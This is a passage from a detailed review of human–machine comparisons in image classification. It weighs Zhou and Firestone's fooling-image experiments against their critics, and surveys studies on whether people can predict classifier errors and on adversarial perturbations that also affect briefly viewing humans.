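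### What would count as fair

Firestone gave a general answer in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), published the month after the *eLife* exchange. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a creature knows (its competence) and what it shows in a particular test (its performance). Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone wants researchers to make similar allowances when they compare people with machines, and calls such comparisons "species-fair".

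He recommends giving people the same limitations as the machine. If they could answer freely, people might describe the image that AlexNet labels "crossword puzzle" as vertical bars on a swirling black-and-white background. AlexNet can't give such a description, so he again defends giving people a list of labels. This leaves open which of the 1,000 labels should be on the list, and Experiment 1 shows that this choice can reduce agreement from about half of trials to little more than a quarter.

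Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, cite the critics' experiments as an example of how a human point of view can influence study design. They ask researchers to state every difference between the conditions for people and for machines, and to test whether a finding holds when the conditions change. In one of their own studies, a classifier told closed outlines from open ones with 99.95% accuracy, so it seemed to have learned what "closed" means. When they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Changing the wrong labels is a similar check on people, whose agreement with AlexNet seemed solid until the conditions changed.

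Firestone discusses another of this group's studies that bears more directly on the choice of foils. Earlier researchers had found that people's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a photograph collapses when the patch shrinks slightly past a certain size, while classifiers' accuracy on the same patches declines gradually. But the researchers had selected those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the classifier instead, its accuracy collapsed too. Firestone concludes that a fair test may need different materials for each kind of participant, just as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money.

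This rule favours the critics when applied to foils. The hardest foil for AlexNet is its own second choice, and AlexNet had more than 99% confidence in its first. The hardest foils for people are the labels that look right to them, which Dujmović and colleagues tried to find. The comparison is still unequal in another way, because the search evolved the images for AlexNet.

Several other designs would be possible, and each would answer a slightly different question.

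**All 1,000 labels.** Offering the full list would match AlexNet's conditions, but both groups consider it impractical. At four labels a second, reading the list once would take more than four minutes per image, or over three hours for the 48 images. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* mentions fatigue as a difference researchers have to plan for, since algorithms don't tire. No single person needs to read the whole list, though. If each of 200 people saw the machine label beside one foil, drawn at random for each person from the other 999, the share who preferred the machine label would show roughly what proportion of the list it beats, and so its approximate rank. Firestone's claim holds only if that rank is well above the middle, and the critics' claim only if it is well below the top.

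Researchers could choose the wrong labels, or foils, by a rule written down in advance and applied to every image. The rule might pick the labels whose photographs are closest to the image in average colour, or the labels that a separate group of people rated most suitable. No rule is neutral, because each defines "hard" differently. Using several rules, from easy to hard, would show how quickly agreement between people and the network falls as the foils get harder, which is more informative than a single score from the easiest or hardest foils.

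In a free-naming test, people would type whatever they saw. This is the most direct test of whether the images are "unrecognizable" in the everyday sense. The 20 outsiders who helped with the critics' later foils did this, but the published methods don't include how often anyone wrote the machine label. Whoever scored the answers would have to decide whether "fire" counts as "volcano". Firestone suggests asking people for ranked lists, because a classifier produces one. Two people looking at Michelangelo's *David* might say "man" and "marble", yet each might put the other's word second.

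The benchmark for free naming should be how often two people give an image the same name, rather than 100%. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring a nonhuman system against an inflated idea of what humans can do. If people rarely agree with one another about an orange curve, their failure to match AlexNet's label is less surprising.

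A "none of these" option would show how often people think that no label fits, which a forced choice hides. But a cautious person would choose it more often than a bold one who saw the same image, so the answers would reflect caution as well as how well the labels fit. AlexNet also has no such option. Asking people to pick the best label and then say whether it fits would record the two judgments separately.

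Restricting AlexNet to the same short list of labels that people see would equalise conditions, but AlexNet would still choose its original label for each of the ten images, whichever foils the experimenter used. If AlexNet gives "volcano" more than 99% when it has 1,000 labels, removing 996 of the others can only raise that share.

A second classifier that played no part in making the images would be a more useful comparison. A label that ranks above 999 others also ranks above any three of them, so the transfer rates that Nguyen and colleagues measured set a minimum score for a test with four options. That minimum is about 64% for a second copy of AlexNet with different starting values, far above the 28.5% that people scored, but only about one in five for GoogLeNet, which has a different design. Those rates come from a much larger set of images, and GoogLeNet might do far better than its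 minimum on these ten. But if it scored near 28.5% against "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", people's difficulty with competitive foils would be little evidence of how human vision differs from a classifier's.

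## Which images are shown

Nguyen and colleagues evolved five regular fooling images for each label, and Zhou and Firestone used one of them. Someone who understood what makes AlexNet label an image "penguin" should also be able to predict that label for the other four, so Dujmović and colleagues used the same labels with different images.

### Five images for each label

People matched AlexNet often on some of the regular images and hardly ever on others. One explanation is that AlexNet learned some categories much as people do and the rest differently. In that case, agreement would depend on the category, and people should match AlexNet about as often on a second "tile roof" image as on the first.

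The critics' Experiment 2 used the ten labels from their test of competitive foils. They had 100 people look at all five images for each label and choose the one most like the object and the one least like it. The images chosen most often in each vote became the best-case and worst-case sets, and AlexNet was equally confident about both. Two new groups of 100 people then judged ten images each, with one group seeing the best-case set and the other the worst-case set. Each image came with the machine label and three random foils, so chance was 25%.

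The best-case group scored far above 25% (t = 20.12, where 2 would already be statistically reliable) and the worst-case group clearly below it (t = 10.58). These statistics imply averages of roughly 52% and 14%, if scores in the worst-case group varied about as much as they would by chance alone. In their reply to the reviewers, the critics give the example of "tile roof". Three quarters of people picked that label for the image used in the first experiment, but only about 17% picked it for another image that AlexNet labels the same way.

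So agreement on one image doesn't carry over to others in the same category. The critics conclude that they found no support for the idea that classifiers learn even some categories in a way close to human recognition. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment allows, because they had screened out images that plainly show their object. That left the chain-link fence, where the idea is most plausible, out of the ten.

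The result does not rule out a weaker version of the idea, in which people use only some of the features that a network uses. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that separate runs of the search produced different kinds of image for the same group of related labels, such as three types of lizard, and inferred that there are many ways to fool one network for each label. If AlexNet responds to several separate features of penguins, people may use only one of them. They could then guess the label of some penguin images but not others, which is what the critics found.

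### What the search tends to produce

In the draft submitted to *eLife*, the three researchers had picked the best and worst images themselves. Firestone objected that this selection was biased. He and Zhou had already suggested that anyone who looks for undecipherable images will find some. The two had instead used the images that Nguyen and colleagues displayed. For Firestone, the question is whether the search tends to produce only undecipherable images or a mixture.

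At the reviewers' suggestion, a vote by 100 people replaced the researchers' own choice of images, and the result was the same. This answers the complaint that the result depended on three people's taste, but the images are still extremes. One group chose the image that looked least like a penguin, and another group then declined to call it a penguin. Even if nothing unusual were happening, the best and worst of five images would lie about 2.3 standard deviations apart, if agreement follows a bell curve.

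Dujmović and colleagues reply that the issue is whether the choice of images matters, not whose choice is better, and that it clearly does matter. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the fence or the tile roof that people and AlexNet share a category. But it doesn't answer Firestone's question of how often the search produces images people can interpret.

The displayed images seem to have been easier than a typical one of the five. People had scored 49.8% on them, nearly as high as on the best-case images for the same ten labels, also with three random foils. The midpoint between the best-case and worst-case groups is about 33%, so the two sets together are still above chance, as Firestone had pointed out for the draft. The midpoint of two extremes is a crude guide to the average, however.

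Independent evidence suggests that the displayed images were unusual. Nguyen and colleagues had picked them for variety, and AlexNet's mean confidence in them was 99.12%, well above its median for all the regular images. Zhou and Firestone used this existing selection and did not introduce the bias themselves.

Neither group showed people a random sample of evolved images with random foils. That experiment would directly estimate the share of images whose labels people can predict, and it could use a few hundred of the 10,000 images that Nguyen later gave the critics.

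### Patches and textures that show the label

People can match some of the images in Zhou and Firestone's other experiments to their labels because the images contain a picture of the thing in the label. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* makes this point about the photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. The photograph with the highest agreement had the machine label "rock beauty", a kind of fish, and the blogger thinks its patch looks just like one. Another patch looks like a milk jug. When the only other option is a random label, a person can choose the machine's label just by looking at the patch.

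Zhou and Firestone count the resemblance in their favour, and they have a point, because the patch shows that the features the network uses to recognise a fish include things that people also associate with fish. But the network made a different mistake from the one the test measures. If a photograph has a subway train in it and a tiny milk can in the corner, a person asked what it shows will say a train. People and the network may classify the patch the same way but differ in how much weight they give it when it covers 2% of the picture. The forced choice hides this difference because "train" is not one of the options.

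The blogger makes a similar complaint about the 3D objects, whose altered surfaces can have a recognisable texture of the target. The machine labels one model of a dog "Indian cobra", and the snake-like texture is obvious. It labels another model of a dog "Airedale", which is a breed of dog, so a person could choose that label over a random foil without noticing the texture.

Cases like the Airedale can't be common. The target labels were picked at random, and about 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dogs or cats, so a dog would get a dog or cat label about one time in eight. Most of the other objects have fewer close relatives on the list. Textures that depict their labels, like the cobra, may be more common. But people agreed with the network far less often on the 3D objects than on the patched photographs, so many of these textures must show their labels less clearly than the patches do.

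### Digits

Zhou and Firestone's altered digits posed the opposite problem, because people had to ignore what they could plainly see. The blogger noticed that people chose 8 most often.

One possible reason for this is that the attack often left stray marks across the middle of the digit, which make it look more like an 8 than like most other digits. If so, people were responding mostly to the presence of extra marks and much less to the particular marks that had changed the network's answer. This would fit the low agreement on these images.

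Zhou and Firestone did not use the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against LeNet, the network that sorts handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues thought these looked completely uninterpretable, and tested them in their Experiment 3. The 200 participants each judged four sets of ten images: regular and static images evolved against AlexNet, and regular and static images evolved against LeNet. Dujmović and colleagues reused the ten regular AlexNet images from their first experiment and drew the other three sets at random from Nguyen and colleagues' images. Ten labels stayed on the screen throughout each set, so chance was 10%. The researchers excluded two people who answered in under half a second on average.

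| Images | Mean agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, regular and static together | 26% | 0.7 |
| LeNet, regular | 13.53% | 0.2 |
| LeNet, static | 10.43% | 0.03 |

The d′ values are new calculations from the means. The value for AlexNet's images is close to what Zhou and Firestone's data give for similar images, but the images that LeNet labels with 99.99% confidence gave people almost no clues to its labels. Agreement on the static was not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.31). Agreement was higher for regular images than for static overall, and a few images accounted for much of the agreement on the AlexNet sets.

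Firestone pointed out that people had matched the regular LeNet images reliably more often than chance (p < 0.0001), and argued that these images were therefore interpretable. The critics replied that people tended to choose "0" (16.8% of responses) and "1" (14.26%). When they allowed for this by looking at only 16 of the 20 LeNet images, agreement fell to 10.2%, which they call exact chance.

This correction doesn't work. Each set had one image for each digit, so someone who ignores the pictures and favors "0" gains matches on one image, loses them on the other nine, and still averages 10%. If the 16 images are those with machine labels other than 0 and 1, which seems likely, their baseline should be below 10%. About 31% of people's answers were "0" or "1", which left 69% for the other eight digits, or about 8.6% each. Agreement was slightly higher, at 10.2%, so Firestone is right that the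 regular images are not pure nonsense. But the effect is tiny, at about one extra match for every three people who judged ten images.

The static LeNet images better answer Firestone's question about what a method tends to produce, because the critics sampled them at random. People could not predict the network's labels for them. Firestone's defence is that hardly anyone claims that networks trained on handwritten digits resemble human vision. The knowable noise conjecture doesn't cover LeNet either. But both points limit the claim that people can decipher fooling images to some classifiers and some ways of fooling them.

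### The eight static images and elimination

Static images evolved against AlexNet are harder to judge, because people chose AlexNet's label more often than chance for each of the eight that Zhou and Firestone used. Like the regular images, these eight were not a random sample, since the search had rarely produced static that AlexNet labels with near certainty.

Zhou and Firestone attribute the rise in accuracy over the eight trials to practice. The blogger suggests that people instead improved by elimination, because the small central blobs let them recognise each image from one trial to the next and rule out any they had already used.

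How much would elimination help? The blogger's fitted line runs from about 23% on the first trial to about 35% on the last, with a chance level of 12.5%. Suppose that a person can match K of the eight images for certain and guesses the rest. On the first trial,

P(match) = K/8 + (1 − K/8) × 1/8

and a value of 23% requires K to be about 1. By the last trial, this person has ruled out the one image they knew and guesses among seven instead of eight, which raises the probability of a match to 25%. That is a gain of less than two points, whereas the line rises by eleven.

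Never reusing an image is no better. A pure guesser who follows this rule still matches one time in eight on every trial, because each wrong guess may use up the correct image for a later label.

This simple form of elimination therefore seems too weak to produce the rise, but with only eight data points to fit, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. People with vague impressions could also gain more than this model allows by comparing each new label with the ones they had already seen. Practice is an imperfect explanation too, because Zhou and Firestone don't mention feedback in their procedure, and people can learn only so much without finding out whether they were right. They could still have learned to look at the middle of the image.

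The first trial is more useful than this argument, because neither practice nor elimination can have helped people on it. They were right about 23% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 0.69 for all eight trials. People could therefore predict the labels of evolved static to some extent, but less well than the average suggests.

### Static made with gradients

For their Experiment 4, Dujmović and colleagues used a faster method than evolution to make static that fools AlexNet. They started with an image in which every pixel had a random colour. They changed it in small steps with Foolbox, a software package for attacking classifiers, until the network gave it a chosen label with more than 99% confidence. They made one set of images to fool AlexNet and another to fool ResNet-18, a later network.

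Their attack is based on the fast gradient sign method, which comes from the same work as the panda that a classifier labels "gibbon". Evolution tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. A gradient method calculates in advance which changes will help. For every number in the image, calculus gives the direction (up or down) that would raise the network's confidence in the target label, and the method moves every number slightly in that direction:

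new image = old image + α · sign(∇ log p(target | old image))

Here p is the network's confidence in the target label, ∇ is the list of the slopes of p with respect to each number in the image, and sign keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The step size α can be very small because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and when each one moves in the direction that raises p, the many tiny effects add up to a large change in the score. The critics repeated such steps until the confidence passed 99%.

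On each trial, people saw three of the finished images and five photographs of the target, and chose the image that contained the target object. Each of the 200 participants judged images from both sets. For both networks, agreement was no better than the chance level of 33.3%. The critics also tested each image separately and found none significantly above chance, which would have required about 80 matches from the 200 people, or 40%.

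If people had found these images as readable as the evolved static, they would have matched the network on about 48% of trials (using the d′ from the first trial) or 54% (using the average). So a general inability to interpret static does not explain the failure. The obvious difference is how the two methods change an image. Thousands of generations of random mutation left visible blobs in the evolved images. The gradient method can stop as soon as the network's confidence is high enough, and it need not change any pixel much, so the finished image may look almost the same as the random noise it started from.

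Even Firestone, who disliked most of the paper, called this experiment its most interesting contribution and accepted that it "really does show chance-level classification". The experiment is the best evidence that people can't predict the labels of some fooling images at all. It doesn't show that people differ from classifiers in general, because the critics did not compare them with a second classifier. The *eLife* reviewers had asked how well ResNet-18 labels the images made against AlexNet. If it did no better than chance, they wrote, people's chance-level performance would show little. The critics responded with the experiment on images that fool many classifiers, but those were regular images, so we still don't know whether a second classifier would label this static better than chance.

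### Whether the eye is to blame

Zhou and Firestone would attribute such failures to the limits of the eye and the screen. Some changes to an image are too small to alter any pixel a monitor displays, and a person who doesn't see them may still recognise objects the same way the classifier does.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images, and that visible changes in colour or pose also fool classifiers.

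Whether the explanation works depends on the images:

- **Regular images.** The critics are right, as Firestone accepts. The worst-case penguin is as easy to see as the best-case one, and people reject its label because of what they see.
- **LeNet's static.** The eye is a poor excuse here too. A digit image has only 784 pixels, and the search started from random greys across the full range from black to white. Anyone who sees the image enlarged can make out every square. People fail because they don't combine 784 greys in the way that LeNet does, and this is a difference in how the two process an image.
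- **Static evolved against AlexNet.** People can read some of it, so whatever guides them must be visible. AlexNet may also respond to finer detail that they miss, which would help to explain why their agreement is modest.
- **Static made with gradients.** This is where Zhou and Firestone's explanation is most plausible. The critics' main reply doesn't apply, because the method did not yield a mixture. People failed on every image. Colour and pose attacks tell us about other failures and not about this one.

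Experimenters could check the last case by subtracting the starting noise from a finished image, amplifying the difference until it is easy to see, and asking people to match it to the labels. If people then did better than chance, they had failed before because the pattern was too faint to see. If they still failed, the pattern itself means nothing to them. Firestone expects people to do better than chance. He finds the images that Elsayed and colleagues made with a model of the retina quite decipherable.

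Even if he is right, limited eyesight explains why a person who looks at the static can't guess "robin", but not why AlexNet is more than 99% confident in that label when the parts of the image people can see clearly don't look like a photograph of a robin.

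## Whether people predict the machine or report what they see themselves

A person who clicks "bagel" for the golden blob may know something about AlexNet, for example that it responds strongly to colour and texture. Or the person may think the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list, and assume that AlexNet gives the same label. Modelling the machine means knowing where its answers differ from one's own, while projecting means assuming that they match.

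Zhou and Firestone called their task "machine theory of mind", which suggests modelling. Projection would produce the same clicks on most of their images.

### Why the two instructions gave the same score

People matched AlexNet on 10.12% of trials when they guessed the machine's answer and on 9.96% when they answered "What is this?". The two rates should be close if people project what they see onto the machine, because they would then give the same answer to both questions.

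The result is also compatible with people modelling the classifier. A fooling image shows no object, so people have no firm answer of their own that could conflict with AlexNet's label. Someone who correctly believed that AlexNet picks the label with the best-fitting colours and shapes would look for that label, and so would someone asked "What is this?", who has little else to go on. Predicting the classifier and reporting what one sees lead to different answers only when a person knows what a picture shows and the classifier labels it differently.

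If scores vary between people about as much as they would by chance, the difference between the groups is between −0.8 and 1.1 percentage points. On that assumption, the instruction to think about a machine raised scores by at most about half an image out of 48.

The perturbed images seem better suited to showing whether people predict the machine's label or report what they see themselves, since everyone can see that a 6 is a 6. But the correct label was rarely among the options, so people knew that the machine had made a mistake and only had to say which one. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* argues that people who know a digit has been mislabeled look for whatever would have caused the error, which takes some skill but doesn't mean that they process images as the classifier does.

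### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that a wide range of classifiers mislabel but people recognize easily. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI* (2019) describes a squirrel that common systems label "sea lion" and a dragonfly they label "manhole cover". Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues collected several thousand of these photographs in a set called ImageNet-A. The Next Web's *AI fails to recognize these nature images 98% of the time* (2019) describes how badly the leading classifiers of that year did on them. The collectors kept photographs because a classifier had failed on them, which helps explain the high failure rate.

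These photographs suit the question well because they contain no added noise that might be too faint to see, and because viewers have a definite answer that differs from the machine's label.

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, ran five experiments. In the first, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. Experiments 2 to 4 tested whether people could also anticipate the wrong label, such as "sundial" for a bird casting a shadow or "broom" for a beach umbrella made of straw. They could, which Nartker and colleagues take to show that people were doing more than noticing that a picture was an unusual example of its kind.

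In the first four experiments, people had to choose between two alternatives. In the fifth, they saw the photographs one at a time in a continuous stream and could still anticipate the errors. This is closer to everyday use, where people have no second picture for comparison.

Nartker and colleagues conclude that ordinary people can "intuit how easy or hard a natural image is to classify". This claim is about people's sense of the image, and projecting their own experience onto the machine would be enough to explain it. Someone who has to look twice at a squirrel in an odd posture may expect a machine to have trouble classifying it, without knowing how the machine works.

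The sundial label is harder to explain by projection, since nobody who sees the bird thinks it is a sundial. Even so, a person offered "sundial" and an unrelated wrong label can notice the shadow and pick the label that goes with shadows. This is the same judgment of resemblance people make about the golden blob. Predicting "sundial" when "bird" was also offered would be more impressive.

### When the right answer is on the screen

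*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments by a group at Rutgers University that gave people that choice. The experiments used ordinary ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015. People saw a photograph and two labels, and predicted which label the classifier had given. The classifier had mislabelled about two thirds of the photographs, and nobody was told after a trial whether their prediction was right.

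Yang and colleagues worked out in advance how three ideal participants would score:

| Participant | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| models the classifier perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| knows every object and projects | 100% | 0% | 33% |

The 76 people who saw only the photograph and the labels predicted the classifier's answer 85.26% of the time when it was right and 32.54% of the time when it was wrong. They were following a consistent rule that worked on the photographs the classifier got right and failed on the others, which is why their overall score of 49.83% looks like random guessing.

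Yang and colleagues also found a wider gap between the two scores for familiar categories. This is what we would expect from projection, because people who can easily tell two things apart assume the classifier can too. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier is more willing to believe that a machine might confuse them.

The 32.54% may show a little knowledge of the classifier, but on these trials a person who misread the photograph would also choose the classifier's label by accident. People chose the true label on 85% of the photographs that the classifier got right and on 67% of those that it got wrong. This difference fits with Nartker and colleagues' finding that people can sense which photographs are hard, but people didn't doubt the classifier often enough to predict most of its errors.

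Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, repeated the test with natural adversarial examples. For each of 30 categories, some easy for ResNet-50 and some hard, they chose a photograph it had labelled correctly, an ordinary photograph it had mislabelled and a natural adversarial example. One trial was excluded for technical reasons, leaving 89. When the classifier was wrong, the options were its label and the true one. For example, ResNet-50 labelled an accordion "vacuum" in the ordinary photograph and "breastplate" in the adversarial one. When the classifier was right, the other option was the label it most often confused with the correct one.

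The 160 participants were split into four groups of 40. One group had no help, and the other three saw saliency maps, example pictures or both. A saliency map is an overlay marking the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classifier's decision.

Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a statistical model. Converted into percentages, the coefficients give the following rates of correct prediction for a typical person and category. Averages over the whole group would be somewhat closer to 50%.

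| Help given | Classifier right | Ordinary photograph, classifier wrong | Natural adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| example pictures | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without help, people did no worse on natural adversarial examples than on ordinary errors. The later study *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), which used the same three kinds of photograph, also found no clear difference in its pilot and treated all the errors as one type. Natural adversarial examples are notorious among engineers, but they apparently surprise the public no more than other errors do, because people who assume the network sees what they see don't expect either kind.

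### What the explanations changed

The example pictures came from a method called Bayesian Teaching, which picks examples by simulating the person who will see them. If the photograph is x and the classifier's label is c, then the probability of choosing a set of examples D is

P(choose D) ∝ P(a learner who has seen D would give x the label c)

The simulated learner was ResNet-50 with a new final layer. For each photograph, the method drew sets of four pictures, two for each of the two labels offered, until one set made the learner more than 80% sure of the classifier's answer. Folke and colleagues call the choice of learner a simplifying assumption. It is a big assumption, because the examples are tailored to a near copy of the classifier and the question is how people differ from the classifier.

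Saliency maps helped more than examples. Yang and colleagues describe a photograph of a barn that ResNet-50 labelled "flagpole". The map showed that the classifier relied more on the weathervane than on the building, and a viewer who noticed this could suspect a mistake.

The maps raised correct predictions on natural adversarial examples from 26% to 49%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so most of the improvement came from people giving up a wrong expectation. They also became slightly worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers. We would expect this pattern if the maps only made people more suspicious of every photograph. The measure d′ can separate such suspicion from a real ability to tell when the classifier is right. Here it measures how much more strongly people favoured the true label on photographs that the classifier got right than on those it got wrong.

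Without help, d′ in this experiment was about 1.3. Saliency maps raised it to about 1.5 for ordinary errors and 1.6 for adversarial ones, and examples lowered it to about 0.8. In the larger experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who saw both maps and examples predicted 43.98% of the classifier's errors, compared with 32.54% without help, but their d′ was 0.65, compared with 0.60. The d′ values are new calculations, and those from Folke and colleagues' data are fragile because 97% is so close to the maximum. People seem to have learned from the explanations mainly that the classifier errs, and much less about when it does.

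Suspicion helped people in these experiments because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. The explanations in Yang and colleagues' experiment lowered people's scores by 6 points on the classifier's correct answers and raised them by 11 on its errors, so they would lower the overall score for any classifier that errs on fewer than about 36% of pictures. For one that errs on a quarter, people would score about 72% without explanations and 70% with them.

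Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people notice particular features that a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output on new images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied five pictures with a classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to seven more. People who saw maps that carried no information about the classifier did worse than people who saw no maps.

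An explanation may also look informative when it isn't. Some recent classifiers explain each decision by crediting it to parts of the picture, such as a bird's wing. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) covered the credited part with a flat colour and found that existing models of this type still credited it with 75% to 95% of the original evidence. That evidence must have come from elsewhere in the picture, so a person who studied the explanation would have learned something false.

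### When people try to outguess the classifier

Neither Rutgers experiment asked people for both their own label and the machine's. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked for both, which shows when people's predictions for the machine differed from their own labels.

Their 149 participants looked at photographs of baseball and other sports. For each one, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, and then learned the classifier's answer. In each of three blocks of 20 photographs, the classifier was right on 14 and wrong on six, so a person who always expected the classifier to be right would score 14.

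One group saw only the photograph in every block. From the second block on, the other group also saw its four nearest neighbours, the pictures that the classifier's internal features placed closest to it.

| Block | Photograph only | With neighbours from block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

People who saw only the photograph labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly themselves. If they had always predicted that the classifier would agree with them, they would have scored about 13.8 in every block. They scored less, so they must sometimes have predicted that it would disagree, and in each block they wrongly predicted an error more often than they correctly predicted one. People do try to model a machine, at least when the task invites it and they get feedback, but forty trials of practice weren't enough for them to do better than if they had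 reported what they saw.

When shown neighbours, people finished just above the 14 that blind trust would have earned. They did better when more of the neighbours had the label the classifier would give, so some of them may just have counted the neighbours. Others formed a theory. One successful participant had expected bats and gloves to matter but decided that "the field and players uniform seemed to be more critical". A less successful one reported that only their confusion had changed during the experiment.

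The neighbours also made people's own labels less accurate, from 98.9% correct in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to "mechanomorphize" themselves, that is, to see the pictures a little as the classifier did. A row of soccer pictures under a baseball picture may also have merely distracted them. Whatever the cause, the drop makes it harder to infer shared vision from agreement, because some of the agreement may come from what people have just learned about the machine.

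### Newer systems

People who project their own perception onto a machine can predict its errors only to the extent that they make similar ones. *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that the mistakes people expect from image classifiers are closer to human mistakes than to the classifiers' actual ones. *Do machines fail like humans?* (2026), which uses photographs filtered to different strengths, adds that a fair comparison of human and machine errors must account for how hard the pictures are to see. People's guesses about a machine may therefore be good at one level of blur and poor at another.

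People also judge a machine by standards it was not designed to meet. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants image sequences in which a simulated detector had highlighted some of the people near a railway track and missed others. An instruction video explained that the system only had to detect people and could not judge danger. Across three experiments, the ratings depended most on where the people in the images stood in relation to the tracks. Participants rated the detector rather than predicting its answers, but they seem to have projected their own concerns onto it despite the warning.

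People show a similar habit with language models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and on average their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) gave 80 people reasoning that a model had written in plain English and asked them multiple-choice questions about which parts of the text depended on which others. They answered 29.0% correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%.

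These recent studies don't ask people to predict a current image model's labels, and the figures for ResNet-50 shouldn't be assumed to apply to one. Projection works better with a more accurate classifier because more of the classifier's labels are correct. The remaining errors could be harder to predict, or they could fall on pictures that people also find difficult, in which case projection would predict some of them.

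### What a correct guess shows

A correct guess on a fooling image shows that the person found AlexNet's label the most fitting of those on the screen. It is weak evidence that the person knows anything about AlexNet. In the experiments where knowledge of the classifier would have led people to give an answer other than their own, they mostly gave their own anyway, and when they did switch, it was often a mistake.

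Zhou and Firestone's stronger claim was that people and classifiers use similar features, and projection supports that claim better than reasoning about the machine would. People could work out AlexNet's labels by reasoning about a strange machine without using the same features themselves, so we would learn little about human vision from their success. If they instead reported what the picture looked like to them, the overlap is part of their own perception, however small it is and however much of it comes from colour. The "What is this?" experiment therefore supports the claim about vision and weakens the case for the label "theory of mind".

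Whether people predict the machine or report what they see themselves matters if they are to supervise classifiers. People who only report what they see will not foresee a classifier's mistakes on images that look clear to them.

A direct test on fooling images would follow Glasgow and colleagues and ask each person which label fits each picture best and which label the machine gave it. Zhou and Firestone asked separate groups these questions, so it is unknown how often the same person would have given different answers. The pictures on which a person's two answers differ would show whether people know something about the classifier and whether they are right about it.

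## Whether perturbations made for classifiers also sway people

Nobody can check whether the features that made AlexNet label the golden blob a bagel also swayed the people who chose that label, because there is no version of the blob without those features. Researchers can run this check with photographs by computing a change that pushes classifiers towards a wrong label, adding it to a photograph, and seeing whether people's answers move the same way. People in this kind of test classify the picture as they see it, whereas those shown Zhou and Firestone's perturbed images had to guess a machine's answer.

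In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), the source of Zhou and Firestone's altered digits, 349 online participants could still read the great majority of such digits. But asking people only what a picture shows would miss a slight effect, because someone who leans a little more towards 5 than before will still answer 6.

### A photograph shown for a sixteenth of a second

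Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people perturbed photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds. People make mistakes at that speed even with unaltered photographs, so a small influence can show up in their answers. The brief exposure also leaves little time for feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which the classifiers in the study lack.

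They built the perturbations to fool ten classifiers at once, because a change that fools many classifiers is more likely to fool one it was not made for. If Pₖ is the share that classifier k gives to a label, the ten shares combine as

P(label) ∝ exp( average over k of log Pₖ(label) )

The combined share is a geometric mean, so a classifier that gives the target label a very small share lowers it sharply. The attack then changed the photograph in small steps that raised the target's combined share, much like the gradient method that produced the critics' static. No colour value could change by more than a limit, ε, of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changes of that size are visible on a screen, but the object stays recognisable.

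They also put a simple model of the retina in front of the classifiers. It blurred each picture more towards the edges, as the eye does when it looks at the centre. Without it, an attack might rely on fine detail near the border that no viewer could see.

The 38 participants each worked with one or more pairs of categories: dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. They looked at a cross, then a photograph, then ten high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing, and pressed one of two buttons.

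If people label a perturbed cat "dog" more often than an untouched one, the noise might only have made the cat harder to recognize, since "dog" was the only other option. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included a control in which they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the object. Two classifiers outside the original ten gave the target label to between 57% and 89% of the perturbed photographs, and to at most 1.5% of those with the flipped noise.

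In a stricter control, Elsayed and colleagues removed the correct answer from the choices. For example, people might see an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only made the airplane harder to recognize, they would have no reason to prefer "dog". People chose the target more than half of the time for all three pairs of categories, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. This is the paper's best evidence that the perturbation steers people and doesn't just confuse them, although the limit on the perturbation's size was slightly larger here (ε = 40).

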